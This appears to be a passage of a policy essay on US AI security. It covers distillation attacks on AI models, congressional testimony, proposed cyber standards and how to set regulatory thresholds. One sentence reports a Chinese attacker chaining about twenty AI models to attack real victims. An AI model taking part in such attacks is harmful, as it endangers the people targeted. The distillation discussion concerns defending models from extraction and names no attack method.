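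Based on the estimate, Lohn asked Congress to fund large-scale research on distillation with newer models and to press the companies to say whether they could defend themselves. If they couldn't, he thought the government might have to use its intelligence capabilities to find the source of the campaigns and disrupt them there. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* likewise argues that companies' own defenses are necessary but insufficient.

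Lohn also wrote that it was uncertain whether distillation violated the statutes on computer fraud, copyright circumvention or economic espionage. A bill to identify and punish the practice had passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously eight days before the hearing, according to CNAS (2026). Lohn thought a similar Senate bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, might be too weak to deter model theft but could still help.

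The estimate was a weak basis for advice. It was a day old, unpublished, and given without numbers, so nobody could check it. But it was enough to justify asking the companies a question, and Lohn used it for little more than that.

### Whether the time for standards has come

Lohn told the commission that the White House effort on cyber standards was perhaps "a little bit early". By the time he said this, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act had put security duties on AI developers, although he found their demands generic and wanted a more specific federal standard. The company XBOW had also topped a ranking of people and firms that find software flaws for rewards, ahead of every human.

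A Chinese attacker using Anthropic's technology had also linked about twenty AI models to attack real victims. Lohn wrote that the tools and techniques were ordinary, but that the AI could try many approaches. He still called the risk that AI would greatly improve China's hacking "more hypothetical than realized" so far. His case for standards therefore rested partly on what he expected AI to do next.

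Lohn wrote that legislators had proposed few bills to make AI developers adopt security measures, and had passed even fewer. In case a federal law proved impossible, he suggested an approach that wouldn't require one. The Transportation Security Administration had issued mandatory cybersecurity directives for pipelines and railways, and both the Biden and Trump administrations had upheld them. CISA has the equivalent role for information technology, and Lohn thought it might be able to issue similar directives to AI developers, or at least make them report breaches. The idea is largely untested, and he wrote only that it "may be possible."

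### Cost, revenue or computing power

Lohn suggested that any binding standard cover companies whose models cost more than a certain amount or whose revenue passes a certain level. He pointed to SB 53, which uses thresholds for computing budget and for annual revenue, the latter set at $500 million. He argued that a company above either threshold can afford to spend something on security and compliance.

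The 2023 executive order had used computing power alone. A developer knows roughly how much computing power it will use before training begins, so a computing threshold, unlike a revenue threshold, can apply before the model exists. But a fixed threshold misses more models as training becomes more efficient.

A cost trigger could fail in much the same way. If "cost" means the price of the final training run, it falls along with the computing power needed. The trigger would work better if it counted everything a developer spends on research, data and failed experiments, but then regulators would have to audit the accounts and companies would argue about which expenses to include.

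Revenue is easier to measure, and it doesn't fall when training becomes more efficient. But it has little to do with danger, since a well-funded startup could build a powerful model before selling anything, and a large company could sell a lot of harmless AI. Revenue alone also has to be enough to trigger the law, because a law that applied only to companies above both the revenue and computing thresholds would still miss a rich developer with an efficiently trained model. It is probably best to use revenue as the main trigger, with capability tests to catch dangerous models from smaller firms.

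### Objections to binding rules

At the hearing, Nigel Cory said he had spoken that week to a leading AI developer, which accepted that distillation was a serious and growing problem but wanted the government to respond gradually, so that a mistake would not undermine American AI. That caution is reasonable for distillation, where even the size of the threat is unknown. It is a much weaker argument against basic protection for model weights, because limiting access to a file and watching for intruders are well-understood measures.

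Lin doubted that rules would change China's behavior. He said the United States spends more on cybersecurity every year and gets worse results, and that China will not stop because Americans "write better compliance rules". But a standard for AI developers would be useful if it made theft harder, even if it did not change China's intentions.

Lohn said rules aimed at the largest developers would not be enough, because he expected many of AI's new uses to come from very small companies that adapt someone else's model. "You can't just target the big one and say thou shalt," he said. Those small companies depend on general guidance from NIST and on CISA's list of flaws that hackers are known to be exploiting. CISA would therefore have to help thousands of small firms while also policing the largest AI developers, and Lohn said it did not have enough staff for its existing work.
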